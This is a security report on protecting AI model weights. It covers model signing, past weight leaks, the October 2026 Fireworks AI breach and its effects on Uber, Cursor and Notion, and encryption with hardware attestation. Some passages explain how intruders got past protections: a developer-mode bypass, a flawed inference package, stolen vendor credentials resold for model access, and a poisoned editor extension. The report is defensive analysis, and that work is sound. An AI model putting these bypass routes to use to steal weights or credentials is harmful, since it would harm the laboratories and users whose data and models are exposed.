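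The signing service can have flaws too. On 3 December 2026 the security company Chainguard disclosed a flaw in Sigstore that would have let anyone with one stolen login token forge signatures indefinitely, although the token should have worked for only a few minutes. Sigstore's maintainers had released fixes on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported the flaw to them. Organisations that verify models with the affected software need to install the fixes.

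### Who signs models

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a company adopting model signing. It has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025, and describes itself in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* as the first major model hub to do so. NVIDIA tells customers to download the certificate for checking signatures from an NGC address. A customer who first does this during a break-in at NGC might receive a false certificate along with a false model. Saving the certificate in advance or confirming it through another channel is safer.

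Elsewhere, the evidence mostly concerns tools, trials and plans. The project released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025, according to the security company HiddenLayer, and published the specification that June. Google (2025) planned to build signing into model hubs' upload process and into training software, so that developers would not have to change their own code. OpenSSF describes an experiment with Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing models and data, that tied each model to its author's identity. As of 2026, the standard is ready and at least one large publisher uses it routinely, but downloaders cannot assume that a given model is signed.

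The number of signed models would overstate the protection, because a signature only helps if someone checks it. To check signatures, NVIDIA's customers have to install a separate tool and run it themselves. Safetensors spread much further, probably because users got it by default. Signing will likely need to be automatic too, with loading programs that check signatures and refuse any model that fails.

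### If the July intruders had altered public models

If the intruders had replaced a model, signing would have protected some downloaders. Suppose the publisher had signed the model with a key kept outside Hugging Face. The intruders could not have obtained that key by taking over the platform's servers or the publisher's account there. Software that required the publisher's signature would therefore have rejected the altered model, even before Hugging Face discovered the break-in.

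That protection depends on the publisher signing the model. If the platform signed whatever users uploaded, an intruder with one of the 14 exposed credentials could have uploaded an altered model and received a valid signature for it. Nesbitt makes the same point about software registries, which give a release pushed with a stolen token the same signature as a real one.

Tampering would have been harder to detect in unsigned models. Users who had recorded a hash before July could have spotted the change, but new users would have had to rely on Hugging Face to find it. People who adapted the altered model could have made matters worse by signing their own versions in good faith. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, proposes a more advanced level of signing that also records which models and other components a model was built from. Investigators could use these records to trace every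 signed descendant of a bad model, although they would still have to discover that it was bad.

None of this would hinder a thief, because signing doesn't make the weights harder to read, and a stolen copy runs whether or not anyone checks its signature. The signature also remains valid on an exact copy, so a thief could use it to prove to a buyer that the weights are genuine.

Signing protects the integrity of model files, meaning that they are what their publisher released, but it does not keep them secret. An open-weight model such as Kimi K3 needs only integrity because its weights are public. A frontier laboratory's unreleased model needs both integrity and secrecy. Encryption can protect its weights in transit to a partner, but the partner has to decrypt them to run the model.

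## Weights held by outside firms: LLaMA, Mistral and Fireworks AI

A company that runs a model for its maker needs the weights in readable form, so the maker depends on that company's staff and security, as it does with anyone else who receives a copy. Meta lost control of a model's weights in 2023 after sharing them with researchers, and the French company Mistral AI lost control of another model's weights in 2024 through a customer. In October 2026 an intruder at Fireworks AI, which trains and runs models for other companies, reached incomplete model weights in some customers' accounts.

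### Two early leaks

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. At two bytes per weight, the largest version took up 130 GB, so an ordinary laptop could store it. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect. In July it let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2, so the leak probably harmed Meta less than it would have harmed a company that depends on selling access to its models.

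In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model with 70 billion parameters to Hugging Face. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The leaked copy stored its weights at reduced precision. At four and a half bits per weight, a model of that size shrinks from 140 GB to about 40 GB. A file that small could leave a network that caps outbound data at 100 GB a day in under ten hours.

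Both leaks probably began with someone who was entitled to a readable copy, in which case encryption would not have prevented them. Mensch said that the leaked Mistral model carried a watermark, a deliberate mark that helps a model's maker recognise a copy. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the maker can work out whose copy leaked, which may deter an employee who has a job to lose, but the maker cannot get the copy back. Giving customers an interface instead of the file avoids this problem, but whoever runs the model still needs the weights.

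### Why Fireworks has to read its customers' weights

Fireworks, founded in 2022, has more than 10,000 customers, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). It runs open-weight models for them and fine-tunes models, which means training an existing model further on a customer's own examples. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $17.5 billion in July 2026.

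To fine-tune a model, a host loads the weights into its processors, runs the customer's examples through the model, adjusts the weights and saves checkpoints. To serve the finished model, it loads the weights again and keeps them loaded while requests arrive. In both cases the processor multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the text, which it can't do at a useful speed if the weights are encrypted. Encryption at rest and in transit therefore stops protecting the weights once the host's machines load them, as it stopped protecting files at the MOVEit servers. The main solution is to run the model on hardware that hides the weights from the host, which the section on encryption and attestation covers.

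Besides weights, a host like this has the customer's examples and often keys to the customer's cloud storage, so that it can fetch new data without asking each time. It may also hold keys to other AI services, because a customer's tests can call those services. The October intrusions exposed all of these.

### The two bulletins

On 6 October 2026 Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It published its first bulletin on 9 October, according to the Chinese news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). *Fireworks AI Breach*, a blog post by the security engineer Marc David (2026), compares that bulletin with the later one. Fireworks first reported that the intruder had reached environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) in evaluation jobs belonging to a limited number of customers. These variables contained API keys and tokens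 that the customers had stored as secrets. At that point Fireworks had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the requests sent to a running model and its answers).

A month later, on 9 November, Fireworks updated the bulletin after an investigation with Unit 42, the incident response team of Palo Alto Networks. The update added account and billing information to the list of what the intruder had reached and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted by Claims Journal. The first bulletin may well have been accurate when Fireworks wrote it, but an investigation will often have missed things after only three days. A customer who took the bulletin as an all-clear for its models would have been wrong.

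The update also disclosed a separate route into Fireworks' systems, through a cloud provider that hosted its research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October. The next day an intruder used the provider to reach those machines and run an unauthorised workload, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Claims Journal, that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. 杨 reports that Fireworks detected this intrusion the day it happened and had seen no further successful break-in to its customer-facing systems after 25 October.

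It is unclear what "incomplete" means, because David's summary refers to "incomplete model weights" and 杨's refers to weights of unfinished models. If the intruder reached checkpoints from unfinished training, each might still run, perhaps nearly as well as the final version. If the intruder reached only some of a model's files, they might be close to useless. A customer needs to know which happened, since only a runnable copy gives a thief the customer's product. It is also unclear from Fireworks' wording how many models were involved and whether anyone copied them out.

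Fireworks said it found no effect from the breach on its Inference, Training SDK and Nexus products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). 杨 adds that these products by default keep none of the data that passes through them. This protects prompts and answers, but it does less for weights, which the host must keep for as long as the customer wants the model to run.

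### Stolen access as a business

Fireworks blames a financially motivated criminal group that resells access to language models. Security companies call the practice LLMjacking, and the owner of the stolen key or cloud account receives the bill. Google and Mandiant described the trade on 2 November. Greig reports that in incidents they had investigated, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. Some groups specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others, who sell it.

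This motive explains the interest in secrets much better than the interest in weights. An intruder can immediately use keys from a customer's evaluation job to access paid AI services, but a stranger's half-trained model has few obvious buyers. Perhaps the intruder copied datasets and models because they were accessible, or searched them for more keys, as the Drift thief searched support cases. The attribution also relies on Fireworks' word, which Bot Mutiny notes it could not check.

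### What Uber, Cursor and Notion reported

Uber told state authorities that an intruder had used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence details in a cloud environment Uber had built for the company, and that Uber's own alerts had not fired, according to David. EconoTimes' *Uber Leaves Total Number Affected Unknown in Driver License Breach* (2026) reported on 14 November that disclosures in three states added up to 7,870 people. Three days later, Lilly's *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (2026) put the number of affected Uber users at more than 149,000. Uber had found no misuse of the data by then, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026).

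The lack of alerts is not very surprising, because many alerts look for failed logins or unfamiliar accounts, and here the expected account logged in successfully and read files it had permission to read. An alert for unusual volume might have worked, unless the intruder read no faster than Fireworks normally did. Uber could also have planted a few decoy records that no real job had a reason to open, and set an alarm for any attempt to read them. Decoys are easy to set up, but they suit vendors that fetch particular files, because a job that reads everything in the store would trigger the alarm every time.

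Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, used Fireworks to train and run models. It had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that the two companies shared. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) draws on Cursor's report of 13 November to describe how an attacker obtained the key. The attacker copied records of what Cursor's coding agents had done, mostly in 2025, for users who had not turned on its privacy mode. Some records contained unmasked API credentials. The attacker used these to get into several business services that Cursor used, and found archived source code, support messages and credentials that customers had sent to the support team.

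Cursor estimated that the records exposed fewer than 0.05 per cent of users and that fewer than 0.01 per cent of customers had API credentials compromised. However, the attacker needed only a few working credentials. On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, a coding tool, into the store from which Cursor's editor downloads add-ons. The altered copies contained code meant to give the attacker lasting remote access to developers' computers, and they stayed in the store for about 11 hours.

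Cursor's *Security notice*, published that day, says at most 5,000 users were affected. Errors in the malicious code, and the lack of administrator rights on most computers, would usually have prevented the remote login. The notice named one altered version of the extension. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Cursor later added a second. The attackers did not compromise Anthropic's own release. An editor that required Anthropic's signature would have rejected the altered copies, just as a signature check would reject an altered model.

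Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify how its customers used AI. Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that the intruders reached chat transcripts from fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's customer workspaces, and that most of the transcripts could not be linked to anyone. Notion disconnected Fireworks and deleted the data it had stored there.

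### One intrusion or several

The companies' statements yield the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds misuse of its internal credentials | David |
| 7 October | An intruder reads Uber's data with the provider's credentials | David |
| 9 October | The provider tells Uber, which cuts its data connections | David |
| 24 October | An intruder reaches Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider | Greig |
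| 29 October | Altered extensions appear in Cursor's marketplace | Cursor |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion about an incident | Greig |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that customer data may be involved | Greig |
| 13 November | Cursor traces its breach to the key it gave Fireworks | Le Monde Informatique |

Uber, Cursor and Notion all point to Fireworks, but David found no public statement confirming that a single intrusion was behind all three. Uber's loss fits the misuse of internal credentials in early October. Notion's could belong to either that misuse or the break-in through the cloud provider. It is unclear whether the attacker obtained Cursor's key before or after that break-in.

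It is also uncertain whether one group was responsible for everything. Fireworks wrote that "the unauthorized third party" had used the cloud provider to get in, which seems to mean the intruder of 6 October. But Claims Journal reports that the evidence Fireworks cited ties the criminal group to the early October incident, and that the company gave no information about who was responsible for the later one.

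The intruder read Uber's data a day after Fireworks had found the misuse and begun to contain it, and Uber could not cut the connection until Fireworks notified it two days later. If Fireworks had suspended all its credentials for customers' systems on 6 October, it would probably have protected Uber's data, but it would also have stopped many customers' jobs over what might have been a small problem. Few hosts would do this without an agreement in advance. A customer with very sensitive data could insist on such an agreement, or at least on a warning within hours of the first suspicion.

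The largest gap is that, as of David's account in mid-November, Fireworks had not explained how its internal credentials had been compromised. Until it does, customers cannot judge whether the new defences address the cause.

### Keys that the customer holds

A customer can keep the master key for its stored files in its own account and let the host use it. The customer can then see each use in a log and withdraw permission at any time.

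This helps little for a model that answers requests all day. The host always needs the weights, so the permission has to stay open, and an intruder inside the host's systems may be able to use it just as the MOVEit thieves used the transfer server's. It helps more for a model that sits in storage between training jobs. If a customer fine-tunes for six hours a month and allows use of the key only during those hours, an intruder who is inside the host for one random day in a 30-day month has about one chance in 24 of overlapping with the job. If the checkpoints at Fireworks came from jobs that had ended, keys held this way would probably have kept them unreadable.

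When a customer holds its own encryption key, the log of the key's use may be as valuable as the encryption itself. Fireworks first contacted Notion 27 days after discovering the October misuse. With the log, a customer can see that someone decrypted a dataset when no job was running, even if the host has noticed nothing. However, the customer has to check the log, and withdrawing the key does not affect a readable copy that an intruder has already made.

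None of this would have protected the secrets in the evaluation jobs, because a program needs the key in usable form when it calls another service. The remedy is to give each job a short-lived token that expires when the job ends.

### Machines that prove what they run

Customer-held keys protect model weights much better if a machine must pass attestation before it receives a key. A stolen Fireworks credential would then not be enough to decrypt a model, because the thief would also need to control an approved machine without the attestation check detecting it.

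The events of 24 October are the clearest case for it. A development machine running an unauthorised workload would not have matched the approved software, so it would not have received a key. But any readable copy already on the machine would still have been exposed.

Attestation may not prevent theft through approved software. Fireworks has to save checkpoints and let customers collect the results of their training, so approved programs need some way to write data out. An intruder who could send commands to those programs might use them to export a model without changing their code. Fireworks appears to have worried about its own transfer functions. 杨 reports that it temporarily switched off self-service upload and download of datasets for batch processing and training. Attestation would also constrain the host's engineers, who change their software constantly, and the customer would have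 to decide whether to trust each new version. A customer with one small model is unlikely to do that well.

### Keeping development away from customers' data

Development machines are a poor place to keep customers' files because engineers try out new code on them, often with broad permissions. Fireworks rented at least some of its development machines from another company. The intruder's workload on those machines led to further exposure of customer data, so the machines either held some of that data or had access to systems that did.

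Keeping customer data, and any credentials that open it, off the development machines would have contained this intrusion whatever its cause. Fireworks would have lost only some research code and computing time through the cloud provider's failure. This separation needs no special hardware and no effort from customers, but it makes debugging slower for engineers. A fault in training often appears only with a particular customer's data, and copying that data to a development machine is much quicker than inventing a test case that fails in the same way. A host could allow such copies for a few hours with the customer's consent, then delete them.

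杨 reports that after the breach Fireworks moved training jobs in its Fireworks Lab product to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection. This is sensible, but it would have helped much less against the 6 October intruder, who started with internal credentials. Isolation protects against stolen credentials only if no credential works both inside and outside the isolated environment.

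### What a vendor's key should open

A customer controls what a vendor can reach, and David's main advice is to restrict each key by scope and network and to send the vendor as little data as possible. Uber and Cursor might have used a network allow-list for the vendor's credentials, like the one that would probably have stopped the Drift thief. The list would not have helped if the thief worked from inside Fireworks, and the public accounts don't show whether that happened.

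Cursor had already limited its key to read-only access to one shared storage area, but Lazzaroni (2026) points out in *Cursor victime d’une cyberattaque* that this did not prevent copying. If Cursor had removed the credentials from its agents' records before sharing them, the thief would have had private conversations but no obvious way into Cursor's other systems. Automatic scanners find many credentials because keys often follow a recognisable pattern, but they miss some. Deleting the 2025 records after using them for training would have removed those too.

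The equivalent for weights is to give a host one model, not access to the store that holds all of them. A laboratory can send an encrypted copy of the version it wants served and ensure that no credential held by the host opens the laboratory's own storage. A breach of the host could then expose only that version. This is the cheapest control that a customer can apply alone, and it would have limited the harm to Cursor more reliably than any measure Cursor could have requested from Fireworks.

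### Customers' models and frontier weights

Most fine-tuned models start from weights that anyone can download, and the customer's additions can be small. In low-rank adaptation, a common method of fine-tuning, the original weights stay fixed and training produces a compact correction to them. For a layer whose weights form an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, or about 67 million numbers, the method can write the correction as the product of two smaller matrices, one 8,192 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,192. Together these hold about 262,000 numbers, 0.4 per cent as many as the original layer.

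At that ratio, the correction to a 2 TB model is about 8 GB. A thief needs to steal only the correction, because the rest is available on a public website. Under the 100 GB daily cap, moving the correction out of the network would take about two hours, compared with 20 days for the full weights. The customer of a fine-tuning service therefore gets very little of the protection that size gives a frontier laboratory.

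The customer also has less to lose. A thief gains a model that is better at a task such as reviewing contracts or writing code in one company's style. The owner keeps its copy but may lose some of its lead over competitors, as well as private information, because models sometimes memorise passages of their training data. The thief gains few dangerous abilities that the public model didn't already have, whereas a stolen frontier model could have abilities that no public model has. Some customers fall in between, because training an open model for months on their own data may produce a model that is expensive and hard to copy.

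Fine-tuning services and large hosts protect weights differently for commercial reasons. A fine-tuning service has to accept data and test programs from thousands of customers, at a price small companies will pay. A frontier laboratory places a few models with a few large hosts, so it can demand dedicated machines, access limited to a few staff and the right to inspect. Fireworks' problems are therefore weak evidence about how well Amazon or Microsoft guards a laboratory's weights.

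They are better evidence about the host's own suppliers. The intruder of 24 October came in through one of Fireworks' suppliers, a route that a laboratory would miss if it inspected only its host. The criminals whom Fireworks blames also seem to have wanted access they could resell, with model weights at most a secondary aim. A state that wanted a particular model would look for the weights first and would have far more time and money, so laboratories should not be reassured that these intruders reached only incomplete weights.

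## Encryption and attestation: giving keys only to machines that prove what they run

Cl0p, the Drift thief and the Fireworks intruder each took over a server or credential that already had permission to read the data, so they did not have to break any encryption. A laboratory can make that permission depend on attestation, and then a stolen password alone is not enough to get the key to the weights.

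The most detailed public design is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (now Irregular), a security company that works with AI laboratories. The design covers inference, which means running a finished model, and assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the protected part of the machine, including the host's network, storage and operating system.

### Two keys and a policy

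The design uses envelope encryption, as cloud storage services do. The laboratory's software generates a random data key, typically 32 bytes long, and encrypts the weights with it. It sends the data key to a key service, which encrypts it with a master key and returns the result, called a wrapped key. The software stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted weights and erases the unencrypted data key. The master key stays in the key service, usually inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them.

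To read the weights later, a program sends the service a request to unwrap the data key. The service first checks the request against a policy that lists who may make it and under what conditions, and it logs the request.

Using two keys is more practical than using one because the key service handles only the 32-byte data key, however large the model is. An ordinary processor can encrypt the weights. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that a single processor core could encrypt at most about 13.9 GB per second. At that rate, encrypting the 2 TB model takes under two and a half minutes. The laboratory can also replace the master key by re-encrypting the data key with a new one, without touching the weights.

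AES-GCM, a widely used cipher, can encrypt only about 69 GB in one operation, so encryption software has to split a 2 TB model into at least 30 pieces. It must give each piece a different one-time number, because repeating one can undermine the encryption. The cipher also adds a tag to each piece that exposes any change to it. If the software records the order of the pieces, an intruder can't drop or rearrange them unnoticed either.

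### A 2 TB model sent to a partner's data centre

Suppose a laboratory wants a partner to run the 2 TB model for customers. The laboratory encrypts and signs the model on its own network, then uploads it to a transfer server. The partner copies it to a storage bucket and from there to a machine with a trusted execution environment. The laboratory keeps the master key, and its key service unwraps the data key only for machines that run approved software. A thief's gain depends on which of these systems they compromise.

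| What the thief controls | What the thief obtains | Can the thief run the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer server | Encrypted weights and the wrapped key | No |
| Partner's storage bucket | The same | No |
| Operating system of the machine running the model | The same, and the power to stop the model | Only by also defeating the hardware or the approved software |
| Approved software inside the protected memory | Readable weights | Yes |
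| Storage bucket and an account that can edit the key policy | Encrypted weights and the data key | Yes |

Ordinary encryption at rest does not stop a thief who controls the running machine's operating system from reading the weights from memory. The main benefit of the extra hardware is that it prevents this.

Encrypting a 2 TB weights file reduces the secret to a 32-byte key. That makes it reasonable to leave the encrypted file in a partner's storage, but the file's size then gives less protection. A thief who has already copied the encrypted file from the transfer server needs only the key, and a transfer cap of 100 GB a day would not delay stealing the key.

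A stolen copy of the weights is a risk even if it is encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can keep it until someone breaks into the key service or finds a weakness in the cipher. Replacing the master key after the theft does not help if the thief also has the old wrapped key and later obtains the old master key. Laboratories should therefore restrict access to encrypted weights and treat the theft of a copy as a serious incident.

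The scheme also does not protect readable copies made before encryption, and training normally leaves many of them. The laboratory can erase these copies after encrypting the finished model, or it can train inside protected hardware from the start, which is much harder. If it erases the copies and then loses the master key, it loses the model, so it needs a backup of the key and has to guard the backup as closely as the original.

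### How a machine proves what it runs

Early trusted execution environments had little memory and needed specially written software. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that newer ones can protect an entire virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others. Ordinary programs can run inside it while the hardware keeps the host's operator out.

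Remote attestation lets a key service in another building check such a machine before trusting it:

1. **Measured start-up.** As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it. The hardware combines the hashes into a value that software cannot set freely: new value = H(old value, hash of the next piece), where H is a hash function such as SHA-384. A change to any piece, or to their order, produces a different final value, called the measurement.
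2. **Fresh challenge.** The key service sends the machine a random number that it will accept only once. Inside the protected memory, the machine generates a new public key and a matching private key.
3. **Signed report.** The hardware puts the measurement, the random number and the new public key into a report and signs it. Certificates link the signing key to the chip's maker.
4. **Comparison.** The key service checks the signature and certificates, makes sure that the maker has not revoked them, and confirms that the random number is the one it sent. It then compares the measurement with its list of approved values.
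5. **Release.** If everything matches, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the public key from the report and sends it over. Only the software in the protected memory has the private key needed to open it.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing a report the machine produced before they tampered with it. The public key prevents them from forwarding another machine's genuine report and receiving the data key themselves. The service also has to reject any machine in debug mode, which lets developers look inside the protected environment.

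The attestation check covers the software only as it was when it started. If an intruder later exploits a flaw to take over the approved program, the measurement does not change, and the program already has the key.

### Including the GPUs

GPUs do most of the calculation in large AI models, so protecting only the main processor would leave the weights exposed once it passed them to the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend the protection to the GPU. A GPU with its own protected mode can receive encrypted data, decrypt it internally and sign its own attestation report. A GPU without one can be attached to the main processor's protected environment, but data then travels between the two processors unencrypted, and the two companies call this approach "not airtight".

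Asad and Grunseid's test machine used the safer arrangement. It had Intel processors and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, and its hardware encrypted traffic between the processors and the GPUs and over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. A key service for such a machine has to check an Intel report and an NVIDIA report, and confirm that both come from the same boot of the machine.

The 2 TB model would not fit on that machine. Each B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory, so the weights alone need at least 11 GPUs, and traffic among those GPUs would have to travel between servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure connections between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently.

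NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 addresses this by treating a whole rack as one protected system. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the system covers 72 GPUs, 36 main processors and the links between them. A 2 TB model fits easily, but the key service has more to check. At the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), NVIDIA said that attesting dozens of processors, GPUs and switches as a single system is a challenge. Each GPU holds part of the weights, so the service should refuse the key if any GPU fails the check. A single faulty chip could then keep a model offline until someone replaces the chip or removes it from the approved set.

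### What the protection costs

Operators will leave protected mode off if it slows their machines too much. Asad and Grunseid compared the same B200 machine with protected mode on and off. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a single GPU of the previous generation on Google's cloud.

| Hardware and task | Loss of output | Source |
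|---|---|---|
| One B200, tuned software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s running a 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s running the same model | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s training a model | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One H100 running a 7-billion-parameter model | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
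| One H100 running a 30-billion-parameter model | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |

Wang and colleagues report their results as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide the gap by the protected machine's output. An operator would need that much extra capacity to produce the same amount of text.

Protected mode hardly slows the GPU's calculations. Most of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from communication with the main processor. Encryption added about 12 microseconds each time the processor sent the GPU a piece of work. In one test, this happened about 185 times per step of text generation, which lengthened each step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Software that sends the work in larger bundles avoids nearly all of this delay. Standard software also lost time because protected mode made the GPU wait while each result travelled back, but a software patch fixed this.

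The slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to remove by tuning. Encryption reduced the speed of those links by 10 to 18 per cent, so the overall loss depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. The overhead is higher than the table suggests for very short answers to long prompts, up to about 14 per cent in one set of tests on eight GPUs.

Protected mode makes loading the weights much slower. Asad and Grunseid measured a transfer rate from processor to GPU of 3.5 GB per second with it and 51.6 GB per second without it. If 16 GPUs each loaded 125 GB of the 2 TB model at those rates, the transfer would take about 36 seconds instead of two or three, which is a minor delay for a model that then runs for days.

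Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting small performance losses. But they publish enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and they also report the bad results. NVIDIA has the same interest, and its own tests found up to 98 per cent of normal performance. The higher losses on the H100 could come from the older chip or from the software, since Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause. Neither study tested whether the protection works.

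On this evidence, cost is no longer a good reason to run a valuable model unprotected on current hardware, if the operator has engineers who can tune the software. Cost is still a concern for training. Losing 10 to 13 per cent of output on a $200 million run, roughly the estimated cost of Gemini Ultra, would add $22 million to $30 million. The measurement also comes from eight GPUs, whereas frontier training uses thousands across many servers.

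### Where the master key is kept

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. The easiest is the key service of the cloud that runs the model, because it can often check attestation reports already, but the cloud company then holds both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them, so the laboratory has to trust the company. A thief who takes over the laboratory's administrator account at that cloud could also get the key without attacking the hardware protection. They could find the weights, edit the policy to give themselves access and request the key.

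A laboratory can avoid this by running the key service on its own machines, outside the partner's control. It then has to secure the connection between the two sites and write software that checks attestation reports correctly, which is difficult. A mistake in that software could release the key to a machine that should have failed the check.

The strictest choice is to generate the master key inside the trusted execution environment and never let it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively making this mandatory. Some of these environments have no permanent storage, so the key is lost when the machine shuts down. A laboratory would need several such machines in different places, and a secure way to pass the key between them, or it could permanently lose access to the model in a power cut.

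Wherever the key service is, the people who can change its policy matter as much as those who can use it. Because LiteLLM's release rule would not have held for long, a laboratory should require several people to approve a policy change, and no single account should be able to remove that requirement.

The laboratory can also keep the key service disconnected except when a machine needs to load the model. A host like Fireworks needs decryption permission all day, but a machine that passes attestation keeps the weights in protected memory and needs the key service only at start-up. If a model loads once a week and the service is online for ten minutes each time, an intruder can reach it for about 0.1 per cent of the week. However, a machine that crashes at night cannot reload the model until someone reconnects the service.

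### Who approves the software

A matching measurement shows that a machine is running the approved software, but that software may still be unsafe. Two incidents in November 2026 illustrate this, both involving small companies that run AI models in trusted execution environments so that customers can send them private prompts.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that the breached server at Phala was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attacker had also broken into a monitoring system outside the protected environment. At NEAR AI, the hardware protection worked, but an attacker used a flaw in an open-source package in the approved software to run malicious code inside the protected environment. If that machine had held a laboratory's secret weights, the code could probably have read them.

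The flawed package was SGLang, a common program for running language models. Asad and Grunseid used a modified version of it for most of their inference tests, including those with the lowest overhead. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise keeping as little outside code as possible in the protected environment, but the packages that make a model run fast are large and change often. A laboratory must write its own, accept slower service or review a lot of other people's code.

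Reviews can miss security flaws. A company called teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July. By August it had pointed out part of the weakness that the attacker later used, but it missed the rest. Miller reports that four volunteer reviews of another service, Venice, including Miller's own, missed a flaw that could have let an insider read users' answers. Publishing source code gives outsiders a chance to find such flaws, but it doesn't ensure that anyone qualified looks for them.

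The approved program may also differ from the source code that reviewers read. An intruder on the machine that builds it could insert code, as the LiteLLM intruder did by taking over the project's pipeline. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer to address this with a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. The laboratory and the host can then each build the program and compare hashes, so an intruder would have to corrupt both builds in the same way.

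Comparing builds also settles a conflict of interest between the laboratory, which wants to be sure that the program does not leak weights, and customers, who want to be sure that it does not leak their prompts. If either side builds the program alone, the other has to trust that build. For weights, the laboratory should have the final say over the list of approved measurements, because it bears the loss if the weights leak.

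Whenever a laboratory fixes a security flaw in the program, it has to remove the old version's measurement from the approved list as well as add the new one. Otherwise, an attacker could start the old version, pass attestation, obtain the key and exploit the flaw. The laboratory also has to restart any machines still running the old version, because they already hold the key.

### Who vouches for the hardware

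The key service also relies on the chip's maker, whose certificates show that a report came from genuine hardware. An attacker who obtained the right signing key could forge a report for an unprotected machine, and the service would send that machine the key to the weights.

Apple's deployment on Google's cloud is the most ambitious attempt so far to limit this dependence. Apple handles demanding requests from its devices on servers it calls Private Cloud Compute, and in 2026 it began running some of these requests on Google's machines, which use Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that its devices will trust only software that Apple has approved cryptographically, so Google cannot substitute its own. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, hardware from at least two independent companies must attest to the software. Apple also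 publishes its software for inspection and keeps a permanent record of every machine in the system, to make it harder to add a compromised machine undetected.

InfoQ (2026) describes the deployment as a preview, with capacity increasing through the summer of 2026. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the same period. The design protects users' requests, but a laboratory could protect its weights with the same three measures: its own signature on the software, two independent sources of attestation and a register of approved machines.

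The AI company Cohere has a simpler arrangement. Its *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that its encrypted service relies on Intel Trust Authority to check attestation reports. This means neither Cohere nor the cloud company checks the reports. But if the server also has an Intel processor, Intel both makes the hardware and checks its reports, so a failure at Intel could affect both. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere also plans to publish the software that serves its models so that auditors can examine it.

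*OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI began testing a comparable service with a small group of customers on 25 November 2026. Like the services of Apple and Cohere, it is meant to keep customers' data from the company that runs the model. Customer demand for such services helps laboratories because it funds hardware and software that can also protect weights, but keeping customers' data private is not evidence that the weights are safe from the host.

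### Sending weights to a customer's own machines

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard designed specifically for weights by OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing. OPAQUE released it as a preview for developers in September. A model's maker signs a list of conditions that the receiving machine must meet, and a key broker releases the key only to a machine that proves it meets them. The maker can withdraw access later. An OPAQUE executive said the manifest "protects the model from the customer", unlike existing products, which protect customers' data.

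A working version would suit customers that insist on running the model on their own site, as Los Alamos does with OpenAI's model. Withdrawing access would stop a machine from getting the key again, but one with the weights already in memory could keep running until it restarts, unless its approved software regularly checks for permission.

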